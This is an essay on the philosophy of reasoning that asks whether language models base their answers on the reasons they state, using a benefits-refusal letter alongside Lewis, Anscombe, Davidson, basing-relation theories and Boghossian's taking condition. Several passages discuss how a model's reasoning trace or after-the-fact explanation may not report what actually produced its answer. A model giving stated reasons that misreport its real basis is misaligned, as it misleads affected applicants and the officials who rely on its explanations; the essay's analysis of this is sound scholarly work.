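# Whether AI Systems Infer from the Reasons They State, and Who Answers for Their Conclusions

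## What it means for a person or a model to give a reason

People give reasons for what they believe and do, and their listeners usually assume that the reason led to the belief or the act. If a doctor says she ruled out a fracture because the X-ray was clear, her patient assumes that the X-ray convinced her and that she would have concluded otherwise if it had shown a break. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give reasons for their answers, often in the same words. People disagree about whether a model's stated reason leads to its answer in the same way, and this disagreement affects who has to justify the answer, or make amends for it, if it is wrong.

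Suppose a benefits office refuses an application and writes in the letter that it did so "because the applicant's savings exceed the limit". The applicant has £19,000, and the rules exclude anyone with more than £16,000. A caseworker may have looked up the savings, compared them with the limit and concluded that she had to refuse. Or she may have disliked the applicant's name, decided to refuse before she opened the financial file, and come across the savings later, when she needed something to write. Or no caseworker may have read the file, because the office gave it to a language model, which produced the same refusal and the same sentence.

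The applicant receives the same letter in each case, and the sentence in it is true. But the honest caseworker would have approved the claim if the savings had been £12,000, while her prejudiced colleague would have looked for another reason to refuse it, such as a missing document. The model's case is much less clear. The sentence might state the ground on which the model refused the claim, or it might be only one of the events that led to the output, or it might have played no part in producing it.

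Three terms help distinguish these possibilities. A *ground* is a consideration that supports a conclusion. A *stated reason* is a sentence that a person or system offers as the ground for an answer or act, whether or not the sentence helped produce that answer or act. A *causal antecedent* is an event or state that helped bring about a later one, whether or not it supports the later one. The prejudiced caseworker's dislike is a causal antecedent of her refusal but not a ground for it.

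### Three senses of "reason"

Ordinary English uses "reason" for three things that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates: a *normative* reason, which favours an act; a *motivating* reason, the consideration someone acted on; and an *explanatory* reason, which explains why they acted. One consideration can fill more than one of these roles. The fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be the finance minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to children would still favour the tax, but she would not have acted on it.

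In the encyclopedia's other example, the reason that explains an action differs from the reason that motivates it. Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, but Othello acts on her supposed infidelity and would cite it if asked for his reason. He deliberates about Desdemona, not about his own beliefs. An onlooker who knows the truth would instead explain the killing by the fact that Othello *believes* she has been unfaithful.

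In the benefits office, the size of the savings favours refusal whoever or whatever writes the letter, because this depends only on the bank balance and the rules. The honest caseworker also refused for that reason. Her colleague refused out of dislike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would not strictly count as a motivating reason, since an emotion is not a consideration. The colleague's motivating reason would be whatever it was about the name that she held against the applicant. She may still sincerely believe that the savings justify refusal. The encyclopedia points out that a person can believe she has two reasons for an act and do it for only one of them. A person can therefore have a good reason to do something, and do it, without acting on that reason.

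Suppose the bank's records were wrong and the applicant had only £9,000. The honest caseworker would then, like Othello, have acted on a false belief. Some philosophers would say she had only an apparent reason, because only facts can be reasons. Others would say her reason was the false proposition she believed. Either way, whether a stated reason is true is a separate question from whether it accurately reports what the person went on. The honest caseworker would be wrong about the savings but would still have reported her basis for the decision correctly. The prejudiced caseworker misreports hers, even though what she says about the savings is true. Checking the bank balance therefore can't show an official which of them wrote the letter, or whether a model that cites the savings based its conclusion on them.

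"Explanatory reason" also has a wider use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* describes as covering anything that features in the explanation of anything. In this sense, ice on the road is the reason a bus is late. Every machine output has reasons of this sort, so it is trivially true that there was a reason why the model refused the claim. Evidence of such a reason does not support the much stronger conclusion that the model refused the claim *for* a reason.

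### Argument and inference

The caseworker's letter shortens an argument: the applicant's savings exceed the limit, nobody whose savings exceed the limit is eligible, and therefore the applicant is not eligible. This argument is valid in every version of the story, including the one in which nobody thought it through before refusing the application.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, takes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman a distinction between arguments and inferences. An argument is a set of propositions, one or more of which serve as the conclusion and the others as premises. It can appear in a textbook without anyone believing its premises. An inference is a movement of thought, as when someone who believes that it rained last night comes to believe that the streets are wet. It happens at a particular time and changes what the thinker believes, or her basis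 for believing it.

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that logical rules concern propositions, whereas reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs. By modus ponens, *p* and *if p then q* together imply *q*, but the rule does not require anyone who believes the premises to believe the conclusion. They may give up a premise instead. A caseworker whose screen shows savings of £190,000 for an applicant who is sleeping in a car might do better to doubt the screen than to accept what follows from it. It would also not be sensible to draw every conclusion that one's beliefs imply, since a finite mind would fill up with trivialities. The argument in the letter can therefore be valid whether or not anyone made the corresponding inference, or ought to have made it.

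The word "reasoning" has a similar double use, for a process and for the written product of that process. Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, warns against assuming that the two have the same structure. The product may be an orderly sequence of sentences, but he thinks the process almost certainly adjusts many considerations to one another in parallel, and he doubts that people are ever conscious of more than its results. He cites experiments with simulated trials, in which subjects first gave their opinion of certain kinds of evidence, such as a type of eyewitness identification, and then decided a difficult case that depended on such evidence. They disagreed about guilt but were very confident of their verdicts, and their opinions of the evidence had changed while they were deciding. A juror who then said "I convicted because that kind of witness is reliable" would be citing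 a belief that her deliberation had helped to strengthen.

It would be unfair to demand that a model be more transparent than people are. Even the honest caseworker's sentence is a product of her thinking, not a recording of it. She differs from her colleague because she based the refusal on the savings. Many philosophers add that she must have taken the savings to support the refusal, a requirement known as the taking condition. The letter alone cannot establish either point about a model, so one has to look at how the model came to write it.

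### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple calculating units whose connections carry numerical weights. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next:

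P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model should, for instance, give "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". The model is usually a transformer, which first turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers then refine that list by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance to the context. This is how the list for "it" comes to include information about the noun the pronoun refers to.

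To turn these probabilities into text, the program around the network picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can *sample*, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose the letter has reached "because the applicant's" and the network gives "savings" a probability of 0.7 and "income" 0.2. With plain sampling, about one letter in five would give the applicant's income as the reason, even though the file and the refusal were the same. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the network gives a token the score *z*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), so a low temperature *T* concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out.

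The weights come from training. In *pretraining*, developers run the network over trillions of words of text and code and adjust the weights to reduce a measure of error, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. This error is 0.69 when the probability of the right token was 0.5, and 0.11 when it was 0.9. The resulting model continues texts plausibly but follows instructions badly. Its training text includes many sentences that explain a decision with a "because", so it also learns to produce such sentences.

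*Posttraining* turns this into something people can use. Developers first train the network further on example conversations. They then have people rank alternative responses and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of response more probable. In one common method, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its score serves as a reward. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward a response when its final answer passes an automatic check. Neither reward depends directly on whether a stated reason reports what produced the answer. A rater who sees only the refusal letter can judge that its explanation is clear, relevant and in line with the rules, but the prejudiced caseworker's letter meets those standards too. Such training may still produce accurate reports, for example if working through the grounds is the easiest way to reach good answers, but the reward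 alone does not guarantee them.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model cannot infer anything because all it does is predict tokens. The argument leaves out later training, which optimises the network for things other than prediction, and it treats the training objective as a full account of what the system does. A network trained to predict the next line of a proof might do so by tracking what follows from what, or by matching surface patterns. Only studying the trained network can show which, because the training objective is compatible with both.

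The word "inference" causes trouble here because engineers use it to mean running a trained model on an input, as opposed to training it. A company's "inference costs" are thus the costs of running its models, such as electricity. Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is, among other things, one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains this as the ability to create output from input without being bound solely by human-defined rules. A spam filter can meet that standard. Neither usage implies reasoning from premises to a conclusion, and "running the model" is a safer name for what the engineers mean.

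### Three kinds of explanation

An applicant who asks why the system refused her claim could receive any of three quite different things.

Developers train many recent models, during posttraining, to write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given the applicant's file, such a model might write that the savings are £19,000, that the limit is £16,000 and that the claim therefore fails, before writing the refusal letter. Since the network computes each token from the tokens before it, the trace is part of the input to the refusal. The trace also lets the model carry out long sequential calculations, some of which the network cannot complete in a single pass. The trace could therefore have produced the answer, but this does not show that it did. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the content of a trace can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final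 answer is correct.

An *after-the-fact explanation* is one that the same model gives once the answer exists. If the applicant wrote back to ask why, the model would compose its reply with its own refusal already in the text before it. A different model, given the same correspondence, could write a reply that was perhaps equally convincing, although it had no part in the refusal. The caseworker's sentence is also an after-the-fact explanation if the model wrote "refused" and then "because", with no trace beforehand, since the words after "because" cannot have led to a word that was already there. However, Millière and Buckner also point to evidence that language models form internal states that anticipate later tokens, so the savings may have led to the refusal before the model wrote anything about them.

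*Feature-importance reports* come from a separate tool, because many learned models take a row of figures and return only a score. One simple method changes the inputs one at a time and records how the score changes. Suppose the model gives the claim a refusal score of 0.92. The score falls to 0.15 when the savings are set to a more typical £4,000, and to 0.90 when the name is changed. The tool reports these drops as an importance of 0.77 for savings and 0.02 for the name. More elaborate methods differ in how they choose the replacement values and how they divide the credit between inputs that jointly affect the score.

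A trace and an after-the-fact explanation are both worded as the system's own reason for its answer, as in "I refused because…". They may not be what they appear to be, as with the prejudiced caseworker's sentence. The importance report instead describes from outside how the score varies with the inputs, so it resembles the onlooker's explanation of Othello rather than anything Othello could offer in his own defence. The figure of 0.77 for savings is not a claim that high savings justify a refusal. If the name had received 0.77, the tool would have printed that too, and an official would have read it as a sign of a fault in the model. Any mistake in the report is an error in the tool's description of the model, not a false report by the model about itself. If an official copies the top line of the report into the letter as "because the applicant's savings exceed the limit", the applicant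 does receive a reason, but the official is the one giving it.

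## Whether a ground can also be a cause

People who doubt that language models reason often say that a person infers a conclusion, whereas causes merely produce a model's output. This assumes that nothing can be both an inference and the effect of causes. An engineer could in principle trace the refusal letter back through the network's calculations to the applicant's file and the training text, and a physiologist could in principle trace the honest caseworker's refusal through her brain in the same way. If a complete causal history leaves nothing for a ground to explain, then she did not refuse because of the savings either.

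### One state, two descriptions

Much of this debate relies on a distinction that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). In the passage that McDowell quotes, Sellars says that when we call a state knowledge, "we are placing it in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and must be able to justify it, rather than describing it empirically. An empirical description of the caseworker might report which neurons fired as she read the bank statement, or that she spent four seconds on the page. Someone who says that she *knows* the savings exceed the limit credits her with a claim she can defend, for instance by producing the statement.

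A single state can be described both as a cause and as a ground. A physicist could record a bishop's path across a chessboard without mentioning check, even though the move puts the king in check. So Sellars's distinction does not by itself rule out a reason also being a cause. It does mean that a complete numerical record of a network's internal activity would not settle whether the model holds its conclusion on a ground. Robert Brandom later developed Sellars's idea into an account of what speakers commit themselves to when they assert something.

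### Lewis and Anscombe

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, thought that reasons and causes do compete. In *Miracles*, Lewis (1947) attacked naturalism, which he defined as the view that only nature exists and that it is one interlocking system in which every event happens because of other events. He compared two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. The man may have often seen it muzzled and noticed that messengers avoid the house, or he may believe it because the dog is black and a black dog bit him when he was a child. Both explain the belief, but the second discredits it, while the first gives evidence for it. This difference doesn't depend on how strongly each causes the belief, since a phobia can be irresistible.

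The argument that Lewis built on such cases has four steps:

1. People can know nothing beyond their immediate sensations unless reasoning is valid, by which he means that it gives real insight into how things are.
2. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
3. If naturalism is true, the system of nature fully explains every thought, and that system is not rational.
4. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the thoughts that lead people to accept naturalism.

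He supported the second step from ordinary practice. Nobody searches the house for snakes on the word of a man with delirium tremens.

A sceptic about machines can adapt Lewis's argument about nature to a network, arguing that its output is not reasoned because calculations, which are not rational, fully explain it. The same premises apply to a brain, so anyone who uses this argument against models must also apply it to people or conclude, as Lewis did, that human reason comes from outside nature.

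Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young Oxford philosopher, read a reply to Lewis at the university's Socratic Club in February 1948. *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) describes her objection to the word "irrational". Delirium is known to produce unreasonable beliefs, so it is a reason to distrust the beliefs it causes. Most natural causes, such as a neuron firing, are *non-rational*, which is no reason to distrust the beliefs they cause. Lewis's second step is plausible for irrational causes, but naturalists are committed only to non-rational ones, so his conclusion does not follow. Lewis accepted the criticism.

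She also argued that explanations by grounds and explanations by causes do not compete. "Why does he think the dog is dangerous?" can be a request for his evidence or for the history of his belief, and answering one request does not answer the other. Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh, in *Critical Reread of a Debate*, list a related complaint, that Lewis failed to distinguish types of "full" explanation. An explanation is full when it answers everything the enquirer wanted to know. A physiologist might one day learn from neurology everything he wants to know about the caseworker's refusal without learning anything about whether the savings exceeded the limit.

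Lewis rewrote the chapter for a 1960 edition. The new version, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, distinguishes two senses of "because" that the dog example had left unnamed. "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause. "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground, since his staying in bed is evidence of the illness but did not cause it. A belief is an event, so it needs a cause to occur, but it is worthless as a guide to truth unless it follows from a ground. Lewis then asked how the existence of a ground could affect whether the belief occurs.

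In 1960 Lewis rejected the idea that one thought causes another simply by being a ground for it, because anyone who thought "This is glass" would then draw every conclusion that follows. He decided that a thought causes another "not by being, but by being seen to be, a ground for it", so a ground can be a cause, provided that the thinker sees it as a ground. He still denied that a natural process could produce such seeing. Someone who has repeatedly found fire where there was smoke will come to expect fire, but Lewis counted this as conditioning. In his view, inference begins when the person asks what connects the two.

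*C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 7* (2013) considers an objection from computers, which work entirely by cause and effect and still give right answers. A pocket calculator displays 56 for 7 × 8 because of its circuits, which engineers arranged so that the display would agree with arithmetic. This refutes the claim that a causal process could match a logical relation only by luck. It doesn't refute Lewis's 1960 position, because he could reply that the calculator does not see that 56 follows. He would presumably have said the same of a network that had learned from trillions of words which sentences come after "because". But his reason for thinking that no natural process could produce such insight is weak. He found it inconceivable that improving a creature's responses could ever turn them into insight, and he compared this with sharper eyesight, which brings nobody closer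 to understanding light. The comparison shows only that some improvements do not produce insight.

Anscombe thought the new chapter better than the old one, but in 1981, in remarks that Smilde quotes, she said that nobody had yet answered Lewis's question about the connection between grounds and "the actual occurrence of the belief". Her own 1948 reply had not answered it either. In that reply, she held that a man's thought is rational if his reasons are good and are genuinely his, whatever else is true about its causes. The savings are a good reason for refusal in both caseworkers' letters, so the two caseworkers differ only in whether that reason is genuinely theirs.

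### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

When the American philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's argument against them starts from the observation, quoted in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without performing it for that reason.

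The prejudiced caseworker is nearly an example. In the original story she found the savings only after she had decided, so they cannot have been her reason. Suppose instead that she read the financial file first, saw that £19,000 was over the limit, understood that this required her to refuse, and then refused because she disliked the applicant's name. Her honest colleague had the same information and understood the rules the same way. If giving someone's reason only meant showing what made the act appropriate, the savings would be the reason in both cases.

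Davidson considered whether a reason could explain an action without causing it, either by redescribing the action or by placing it in a context or pattern that makes sense of it. These proposals do not distinguish the two refusals, since both fit the pattern of a benefits office applying its rules. A causal account does distinguish them, because the honest caseworker's belief about the savings caused her refusal, while her colleague's belief about them played no part in the other refusal. This is an argument to the best available explanation, so a non-causal account that distinguished the refusals in the same way would weaken it. No non-causal account has displaced the causal one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of action, calls the view that reason explanations are "somehow" causal the dominant position.

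One common objection was that causes work by laws, and there is no law that everyone who learns of excess savings refuses the claim. Davidson agreed that no such law exists, but denied that the law has to be stated in those terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a disaster reported on page 13 of another, no law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Some law covers the two events when they are described in other terms, such as wind speed and air pressure. Likewise, the caseworker's belief can cause her refusal even if the only strict laws concern the physics of her brain. A model's processing of the savings figure could cause its refusal in the same way, although a complete account of the mechanism would mention only numbers and weights.

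### When a reason causes the right act in the wrong way

Davidson's 1963 article gives only necessary conditions for acting for a reason, and he later produced the best-known case in which a causal link is not enough. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and the other man falls. His desire and belief favoured letting go and caused him to let go, but he did not do it for that reason, or even on purpose. Philosophers call such a route from reason to effect a *deviant causal chain*.

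Beliefs can come about in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports an example by Alvin Plantinga in which a man suddenly sees Sylvia and is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief about the leg, but is not his evidence for it. Broome gives another example in *Responses*. You notice the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop, and the thought reminds you that a building once stood there. Your belief about the sunset has caused your belief about the building, but you have not reasoned from one to the other.

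In both cases the earlier belief does not support the later one, so a critic might suggest that when a belief does support the one it causes, causation is enough to make it the basis. The climber already counts against this, and so does a case from the benefits office that involves a belief. A caseworker reads that an applicant has £19,000 in savings. The figure reminds her of a file numbered 19000. She misremembers that file as this applicant's and as marked "ineligible", so she concludes that he is ineligible. The savings support her conclusion and caused it, but she based it on her faulty memory of the file.

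Adding that the reason must cause the belief "in the right way" classifies all these cases correctly, but only because it leaves the right way undefined. Much of the later work has been on defining it.

### What it takes to base a belief on a reason

The *basing relation* connects a belief to the reason for which someone holds it. In Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II*, a brain lesion causes Jessie to have beliefs for which she has no reasons of her own. Bobby expects to meet an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie, so he does have a reason, though a bad one.

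*Causal* accounts hold that a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains it in a suitable way. Sylvia and the tea show why "in a suitable way" is needed. Keith Lehrer devised the opposite kind of counterexample, in which a reason seems to be the basis of a belief without causing it. A lawyer's client certainly committed seven gruesome murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes that his client is innocent of the eighth because of a reading of fortune-telling cards, which he trusts. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He recognises that it is sound, but he wants the case closed so badly that the argument alone could never have convinced him, and he still holds his belief only because of the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, which would require his belief to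 rest on it. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, and the case of the prejudiced caseworker suggests why. The lawyer can defend his belief with the argument, just as she can defend her refusal with the savings, but neither holds the conclusion for that reason.

Marshall Swain proposed a *counterfactual* account that supports Lehrer's view. On this account, a belief is also based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. If the lawyer had still believed his client innocent without the cards, the desire that blocked the argument would have had to be absent too, and the argument would have caused his belief. Joseph Tolliver replied with the example of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time each complete swing takes. For small swings the period is *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the length and *g* the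 acceleration due to gravity. She bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But the formula can also be used to calculate the length from the period. If she had never measured the pendulum and had somehow held both beliefs anyway, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore counts the period as a basis for her belief about the length, although she calculated the period from the length. A defender might exclude the extra inference that she would have had to make, but would then need a principled way to say which extra steps count.

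*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a simpler *dispositional* account, on which someone bases a belief on a reason if she is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. This is close to asking whether the honest caseworker would have approved the claim at £12,000. The account gives the wrong result when someone has two reasons and each is sufficient. If the caseworker refused the claim both because of the applicant's savings and because the applicant lives abroad, correcting the savings figure would not change her mind, even though the savings were one of her reasons. So if an answer stays the same when a reason is removed, that is only weak evidence that the reason played no part in it.

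*Doxastic* accounts (from the Greek word for belief) hold that a belief is based on a reason if the person believes the reason is a good one. In one counterexample, Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be absurd to conclude that Ezekiel's belief that it is raining is now based on his belief in God. Doxastic accounts also have trouble with young children, who seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence.

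Three more recent proposals keep the causal idea and try to exclude deviant chains. Kevin McCain requires the reason to be a *direct* cause of the belief. This rules out the Sylvia case, because fright and spilt tea come between seeing her and noticing the pain. It also means that a conclusion reached in several steps rests only on the last of them. McCain accepts this, but says the conclusion still *depends* on the earlier premises. The requirement is hard to apply to a network. The savings figure affects the output through many successive layers, so whether it is a direct cause depends on whether each layer counts as a separate link.

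Ru Ye requires the reason to cause the belief *because* the person believes that it supports it. This resembles Lewis's "seen to be", without his claim that nature could not produce such a thing. John Turri instead requires the causal process to manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning by modus ponens. Dropping tea at the sight of Sylvia involves no such habit. None of these proposals has settled the matter. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz 1997) called a causal analysis the standard view but found no generally accepted analysis. Korcz later proposed that either suitable causation or a suitable belief about the reason is enough, provided that the reason and the conclusion themselves helped to produce that belief.

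### The caseworker and the model

The accounts disagree about the prejudiced caseworker who had read the file. She sincerely believes that the savings justify a refusal, so on a simple doxastic account they are her basis for refusing. Swain's account gives the same result if the savings would have led her to refuse without her dislike. On an ordinary causal account they are not her basis, because they neither produced nor sustain her decision. The causal account's result is what matters to an applicant who asks why the office refused her, and to the next applicant with an unwelcome name and only £12,000.

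If that verdict is right, a conclusion can be both inferred and caused. The honest caseworker's refusal rests on the savings partly because they caused it, and it could not rest on them in that way if they had played no part in causing it. To show that the model did not refuse on a ground, a critic has to show that its refusal was caused in the wrong way, not just that calculations produced it.

The network might compare the savings of £19,000 with the £16,000 limit in its instructions. It might refuse because "19,000" often appeared near refusals in its training text, in which case the savings would cause the refusal much as the file number did. Or it might respond to the name, and the savings would have no effect. A network working in any of these ways could write the same letter. If the office raised the limit to £25,000, a network that makes the comparison would approve the claim, while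 one that relies on the association would still refuse it. Changing the name would reveal a network that responds to names.

Even a network that makes the comparison would satisfy some of these accounts more easily than others. Turri's account requires a cognitive habit, and a stable disposition to go from "over the limit" to "not eligible" could count as one. Ye's account also requires a belief that the savings support the refusal, and that belief must explain why the savings led to the refusal. Boghossian, who also requires a reasoner to base the conclusion on the premises, thinks that inference requires something like Ye's additional condition.

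## Inference as something a reasoner does

Boghossian (2012) introduces his extra condition in *What is inference?* with the example of a habitual depressive. Whenever this man thinks that he is having fun, he then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, so McCain's requirement of direct causation would not exclude the case. The second thought also depends on the content of the first, since a thought about the weather would not have set it off. Yet the man has not inferred that the world is full of suffering from the fact that he is having fun.

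Boghossian finds the missing element in a remark by the German logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgement because we are aware of other truths that justify it. Frege's wording excludes inferences that start from false premises or use bad reasoning, so Boghossian loosens it. His version, the *taking condition*, says that the thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this. Boghossian offers it only as a necessary condition. He accepts that the taking must cause the conclusion "in the right way", so the problem of deviant causal chains remains.

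Boghossian's main argument for the condition is that reasoning is something a person does, with the aim of working out what her other beliefs support. This makes his account *agential*. He also argues that the condition explains two things that are otherwise puzzling. First, a mathematician should be troubled to learn that her premises only make her conclusion probable, while a scientist need not be. Boghossian attributes the difference to how each of them took the premises to bear on the conclusion. Second, nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem in one step from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, even though he holds that it follows from them. He thinks this is because an ordinary person can't take the axioms to support the theorem without going through a proof.

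### From explicit reasoning to machines

In his 2018 essay, Boghossian arranges everything people call inference on a scale. *Inference 2.0*, or fully explicit reasoning, is at the top. A caseworker at this level considers the applicant's savings, asks herself what follows, sees that they require a refusal and refuses for that reason. She also knows which principle makes this a good step. At level 1.75 she doesn't know the principle, but it still seems to her that the premises support the conclusion.

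Inference at level 1.5 is quick and effortless. Someone remembers that it rained last night and immediately concludes that the streets are wet. She is aware of both thoughts, but not of asking a question or of judging that one thought supports the other, although she could do both. Children at level 1.25 may not be able to. Jack is playing hide-and-seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks she would not have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another one.

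The first of the remaining, unnumbered cases is the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest but stops doing so for an animal it has found to be harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz said that the visual system makes unconscious inferences. Philosophers call such processes *sub-personal*, because a part of the person carries them out rather than the person. According to *Literal Perceptual Inference*, Helmholtz questioned whether the word "conclusion", in its ordinary sense, applied to perception. The last cases are computers, calculators and "intelligent" machines.

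Boghossian thinks that what we want a notion of inference for determines which of these belong together. He wants one for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and he gives it three features. The first is *basing*, which means that a thinker who infers makes the premises her reason for believing the conclusion. The second is *quality*, which means that others can then assess her belief as resting on good or bad reasons. The third is *responsibility* for having reasoned well or badly. Quality does not guarantee responsibility. For example, a doctor can assess a patient's digestion as good or bad, but because the patient doesn't control it, people hold her responsible for it only indirectly, if at all.

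The argument that excludes machines is short:

1. A process is inference, in the sense that matters to epistemology, only if it is apt to hold the reasoner responsible for how well it goes.
2. This is apt only if the process is something the reasoner does and controls, and could have done differently.
3. We do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning. At best we hold their designers, builders or users responsible.
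4. So machines do not infer in this sense.

The claim about control explains why responsibility matters to inference, but the conclusion that machines do not infer doesn't depend on it. Boghossian starts from the fact that we don't hold machines responsible, rather than deriving this from their lack of control. He excludes the visual system in a similar way, and adds that its processes are not under the thinker's rational control. He counts children as able to infer, partly because adults tell them not to jump to conclusions.

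### Whether the exclusion of machines is circular

The third premise is about what people do, while the first is about what it would be apt to do, so the argument also has to assume that our practice is right. People might have reasons unrelated to inference for not blaming a benefits program. For example, a fine would have no effect on the program, and an applicant can more usefully complain to the office that installed it.

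In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies objects that this way of arguing proves too much. Toddlers and animals act for reasons, good or bad, and we do not hold them responsible for what they do. Smithies suggests that responsibility requires the capacity to reflect on one's reasons and to regulate one's beliefs and actions accordingly. If so, a creature that is not responsible might lack only this capacity and still infer.

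Boghossian can reply that he explicitly stipulates which notion of inference he is interested in. The stipulation is legitimate, but it means his argument shows only that machines have no process with all three marks. The argument gives no reason to deny that a network that compares the £19,000 with the £16,000 limit might base its refusal on the savings, or that an official could judge that to be a good basis.

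The stipulation also matters for arguments about responsibility. Suppose a company says that its model can't be responsible for a wrongful refusal, because responsibility requires inference and models do not infer. If the company relies on Boghossian's argument for the claim that models do not infer, its reasoning is circular, because it has already assumed that we are right not to hold models responsible. It could avoid this by showing on other grounds that the model does not infer, for instance by showing that the model has no control over its conclusions or never takes anything to support anything else.

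The taking condition could provide such grounds. Boghossian argues that a transition can have his three marks only if the thinker has an aim and a taking state. If a model had no taking states, it would fail the condition whatever anyone thought about blaming it. The company's argument would then also depend on the claims that the taking condition is true and that models do not meet it.

### Carroll's Tortoise and the two regresses

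It is hard to say what a taking state could be. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple geometrical argument but not its conclusion, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. The argument in the benefits letter would serve just as well:

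- A: The applicant's savings exceed the limit.
- B: Nobody whose savings exceed the limit is eligible.
- Z: The applicant is not eligible.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further premise, C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees to C but still does not accept Z. Achilles now needs a premise D, stating that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise can agree to every premise Achilles adds without ever drawing the conclusion.

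If the caseworker's taking A and B to support Z were a further premise, C, the taking condition would require her to take A, B and C together to support Z, and so on without end. So the taking must contribute to her inference in some way other than as a premise. Boghossian distinguishes two regresses that threaten any account of how it does so. One concerns how a thinker enters the taking state, and the other how that state leads her to the conclusion.

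He uses the name *ingress regress* for the problem of how a reasoner enters the taking state. If the caseworker inferred that A and B support Z, that inference needed its own taking state, which she would also have had to infer. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, give the example of believing that the fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler used it. People would ordinarily reach such a belief by applying a general principle about fingerprints to this weapon, which is already an inference.

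Boghossian replied in 2018 that the regress ends in intuition. It simply strikes the caseworker that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be too. An intuition, like a visual appearance, can justify a belief without needing justification itself. This is plausible for modus ponens but less so for fingerprints, because someone had to discover that they are good evidence of who held a weapon. Boghossian allows that some taking states derive from others, so he could say that the detective's taking state comes from earlier inferences that began with intuitions. But an ordinary piece of detection would then depend on a good deal of earlier reasoning.

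The *egress regress* concerns what happens once the caseworker is in the taking state. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, presents it as a dilemma about the state's content. If the content is general and licenses every step of a certain kind, the caseworker must recognise that the step from these savings to this refusal is of that kind and conclude that she may take it, which is another inference. If the content concerns only this applicant, she would need a new state for each file, since people can make an unlimited number of inferences of the same form. It seems that she could reach each new state only by inferring it from something more general.

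In 2012 Boghossian wanted to explain inferring as following a rule, but following a rule itself seemed to require inference. For example, someone whose rule is to answer emails immediately has to recognise that an email has arrived and conclude that she should answer it now. He found no solution to this problem and decided that following a rule must be a basic capacity that nobody can analyse further.

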